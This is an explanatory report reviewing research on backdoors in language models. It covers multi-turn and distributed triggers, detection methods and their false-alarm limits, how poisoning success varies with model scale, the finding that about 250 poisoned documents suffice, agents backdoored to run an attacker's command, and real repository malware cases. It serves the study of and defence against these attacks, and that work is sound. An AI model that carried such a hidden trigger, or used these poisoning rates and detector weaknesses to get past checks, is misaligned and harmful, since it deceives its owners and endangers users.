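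One of the eight backdoors needed two conditions in the same prompt, which makes it relevant to distributed triggers. It was also the hardest to isolate. Prompts with the complete trigger were 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses were 3.7 above, a gap of 3.3. For the other seven backdoors, the gap ranged from 6.8 to about 200. The smaller gap may not matter to a tester, since a near miss that stands out is still a clue. All of these tests used single prompts, and a tester looking for a multi-turn backdoor would need a collection of conversations that came close to the trigger.

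Haselhorst and colleagues also checked one of their backdoored models for the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner relies on, and found only weak evidence of them. The scanner's detection rate may therefore be lower for backdoors unlike the ones in its tests.

*BackFlush* (2026) compares how easily a suspect model and a clean model learn a new backdoor. On Llama-3.2-1B, the model that already had a backdoor started with a lower training error than the clean one, and the gap was about the same whether it had one backdoor or nine. ICLScan uses the same idea, but with examples in a prompt instead of training.

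An owner who has the original base model can also examine how fine-tuning changed its weights, without running any conversations. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a test that flagged every backdoored model in the study. The test sets its threshold using clean fine-tuned models, and at first two of six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step) also exceeded it. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the test still detected all 50 backdoored models in that run. With only six clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 39%. The initial false alarms also show how much a detector can depend on its reference models, which matters because an owner often doesn't know how someone else trained the model they received.

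## Do the results carry over to larger and deployed models?

No one appears to have published measurements of a multi-turn backdoor in a frontier model, so how well the results carry over is unknown. In the five main studies, researchers planted the backdoors themselves in openly available models, probably none larger than about 8 billion parameters. Experiments with simpler triggers suggest that larger models are at least as easy to backdoor as small ones.

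### How large were the models?

Chen and colleagues used chatbots with at most 350 million parameters, while Yang and colleagues, Tong and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues used models with 1.1 to 8 billion.

The possible exception is a model that Zhang and colleagues call "DeepSeek-R1", whose size they don't give. The original DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly 100 times as many as the 7-billion-parameter models in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues probably used one of the small "distilled" versions, which are Llama or Qwen models trained on the original's answers. Lu and colleagues used a distilled version with 8 billion parameters and call it "DeepSeek" in their results. Zhang and colleagues' baseline model also scored only 6.76 out of 10 on MT-Bench, about 1.6 points above Llama-2-7B, which would be surprisingly low for the original. Because the model's size is unconfirmed,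 this result shouldn't count as evidence about large models.

Deployed products may also differ from these test models in having a system prompt, filters and limits on how the model chooses its words. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack fails if such restrictions keep the trigger word out of the model's reply, or if the service doesn't keep the earlier conversation.

The researchers also had more control than most outsiders would, because in all five studies they could alter the fine-tuning data or the training code. Companies usually keep their fine-tuning data private, so an outsider may be able to alter only the web text used in pre-training. The studies are therefore a better guide to the risk from a tampered model in a public repository than to the risk in a large company's own product.

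### Are larger models easier to backdoor?

Yang et al. and Tong et al. came to opposite conclusions about model scale. Yang et al. write that the harm from backdoors "may become more pronounced as the model scale increases". With two harmful topics, their attack success rate rose from 76% on TinyLlama-1.1B to 94% on Vicuna-7B, but was 89% on the slightly larger Llama-3.1-8B. With one harmless topic, TinyLlama's backdoor scored only five points lower than Llama-3.1's after subtracting the clean models' scores, and chance could explain that gap.

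The training also differed. TinyLlama's batches were twice as large, so its weights were updated half as often, and Llama-3.1 had a lower learning rate. Either difference could have affected how well a model learned the rule.

Tong and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B needed a poisoning rate of about 20% to match Mistral-7B at 5%. They suggest that smaller models learn backdoors more easily because a backdoor is a kind of shortcut. However, the averages over their three kinds of trigger support this only at the lower poisoning rates:

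| Poisoning rate | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 68% |
| 10% | 97% | 82% |
| 20% | 88% | 91% |

Size is also unlikely to explain the gap. The two models have the same number of layers with the same dimensions, and nearly all of Llama-3's extra parameters come from its larger vocabulary. Differences in pre-training are a more plausible cause.

There is no clear pattern in Lu and colleagues' results either. Their smallest model, Qwen3-4B, had the second-highest ASR, and Llama-2-7B had the lowest.

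None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in pre-training data, vocabulary and safety training. A fair test would train several sizes of one model family in the same way and repeat each run. The multi-turn studies did not do this, but some studies of simpler backdoors came closer.

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) tested models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the average ASR of three attacks rose from 78.63% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.23% at 14 billion. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examined LoRA adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour. Qwen 2.5 needed fewer poisoned examples at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, but the results at 7 billion come from three training runs at the lower poison counts and only one at the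 higher counts.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic of the three tests in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pre-trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on the same amount of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger made an agent run an attacker's command. In one version, the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, and in the other it was a rare string.

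| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures aren't comparable with ASRs elsewhere, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them worked. An attack that works on only 8% of single attempts could score 92.7% this way.

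The rise with model size is large for the ordinary-text trigger but less certain for the rare string. The 10.5% is an average of three training runs, one of which scored 20.0%, so the other two averaged less than 6%, not far above the 4.0% for the middle-sized model.

Tests on clean inputs again did not reveal the backdoors. Without the trigger, the backdoored agents gave the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of trials. The backdoored 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but say that confirming this would take far more computing power than they had. They also did not test triggers that require a combination of conditions, which many multi-turn backdoors use.

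It is also unclear whether backdoors are harder to remove from larger models. In *Sleeper Agents*, safety training removed the backdoor from the smallest models but not from the largest. Yang and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with re-alignment leaving the most of the backdoor's effect in TinyLlama and the least in Llama-3.1. However, their models come from different families, so the difference may not be due to size.

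### Does a larger model need more poisoned documents?

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. Researchers used to assume so, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. For attackers who can only post text on the web, the answer determines how much they need to post.

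They trained models of four sizes from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. With three runs of each combination, this made 72 models. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, so their share of the training text was much smaller for the larger models:

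| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a fixed phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by the rise in perplexity when they added the phrase to 300 test prompts, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. At every model size, the rise was above 200 with 250 poisoned documents, and the attack failed with 100.

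The effect varied somewhat with model size. In Anthropic's published charts, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the larger ones. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460. The main finding still holds, since the 13-billion-parameter model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest one despite training on more than 20 times as much clean text.

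Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples needed changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Of these experiments, this one came closest to testing a deployed commercial model, but the researchers altered only their own copy, and the trigger was in a single message.

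The result doesn't predict how many documents a multi-turn backdoor would need. A model can learn to produce gibberish after one phrase without learning to combine information from different turns or to ignore partial triggers. Some of the experiments checked that strings resembling the trigger didn't activate the backdoor, but this is easier than recognising that only one of two topics has come up. The pre-training experiments also tested models before any chat training, and chat training could weaken a backdoor.

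Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, and notes that earlier work found it harder to bypass safety training than to make a model produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cautions that the study doesn't prove 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

A later experiment by Hu and colleagues supports this caution. In one run, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on data that included 2,500 poisoned documents with the rare-string trigger. After all the clean training, the agent gave the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. The poisoned documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, similar to the amount in Souly and colleagues' attack, which used longer documents. The much weaker result could come from the more complicated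 behaviour, the later training or both.

### Has anyone found one outside research?

There is no public record of a multi-turn backdoor in a model distributed or deployed outside research. The confirmed attacks through public model repositories involve ordinary malware, which runs when someone loads a file and doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer described one such attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*. The repository imitated an OpenAI release and had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. It included a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. heise online's report *Hugging Face* covers an earlier case, in which attackers hid code in the model files themselves. Opening one of these files gave the attackers remote access to the computer.

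These cases show that attackers use model repositories and that many people download files from unofficial sources, but not that attackers are training hidden rules into models. Hidden rules also need different defences, because a scanner that looks for malicious code in a file would not find them.

PoisonGPT, an altered model that spread false information, is closer to a backdoor. The security company AISLE cites it in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* as proof that this kind of attack has "already happened in the wild". PoisonGPT did appear on a public repository, but AISLE also calls it a demonstration, so it is not evidence of a criminal attack.

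The largest demonstration was a puzzle contest run by the trading firm Jane Street. zxsimon, a contestant, writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that the organisers apparently used 20,000 GPU hours to train backdoors into three DeepSeek-V3 models, each with 671 billion parameters. zxsimon lists trying many random prompts among the approaches that didn't quite work. The contest suggests that models of this size can be backdoored, but it does not provide an attack success rate to compare with those of the smaller models. The organisers also presumably wanted someone to find the triggers, which a real attacker would not.

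The lack of a known multi-turn case is only weak evidence that none exists, because a model's owner could easily miss one. But attackers may have little reason to use a multi-turn backdoor. Malware in a model file works as soon as the victim opens it, while a multi-turn backdoor takes more work to build and may never activate.

### What do laboratories and official bodies say about testing?

Souly and colleagues, whose team includes the UK government's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2025 that typical evaluations can fail to detect backdoors. They called for defences at several stages, including filtering the data before training and searching the finished model for hidden behaviour. Microsoft said in February 2026 that detection is "inherently challenging" because backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. It argued that a useful test can't assume anything about the trigger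 or the behaviour it causes.

According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the International AI Safety Report also highlights the 250-document result as a reason to doubt that larger datasets dilute the risk. AISLE notes that OWASP, a non-profit security group, lists data and model poisoning among the top risks for language-model applications. The listing is useful, but it doesn't give developers a way to test for poisoning.

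Anthropic is more optimistic about defence. It describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the model. This argument is reasonable for a company that trains its own models, but much less reassuring for someone who downloads a finished model and never sees the training data.

Hu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, recommend checking what an agent is about to do instead of relying on finding the trigger. For example, the software could run commands in an isolated environment and ask a person to approve risky ones. Such checks could stop a backdoor that emails a private conversation to an attacker, whatever the trigger. They would not help when the harm is in the reply itself, such as a dishonest recommendation or an answer to a dangerous question.
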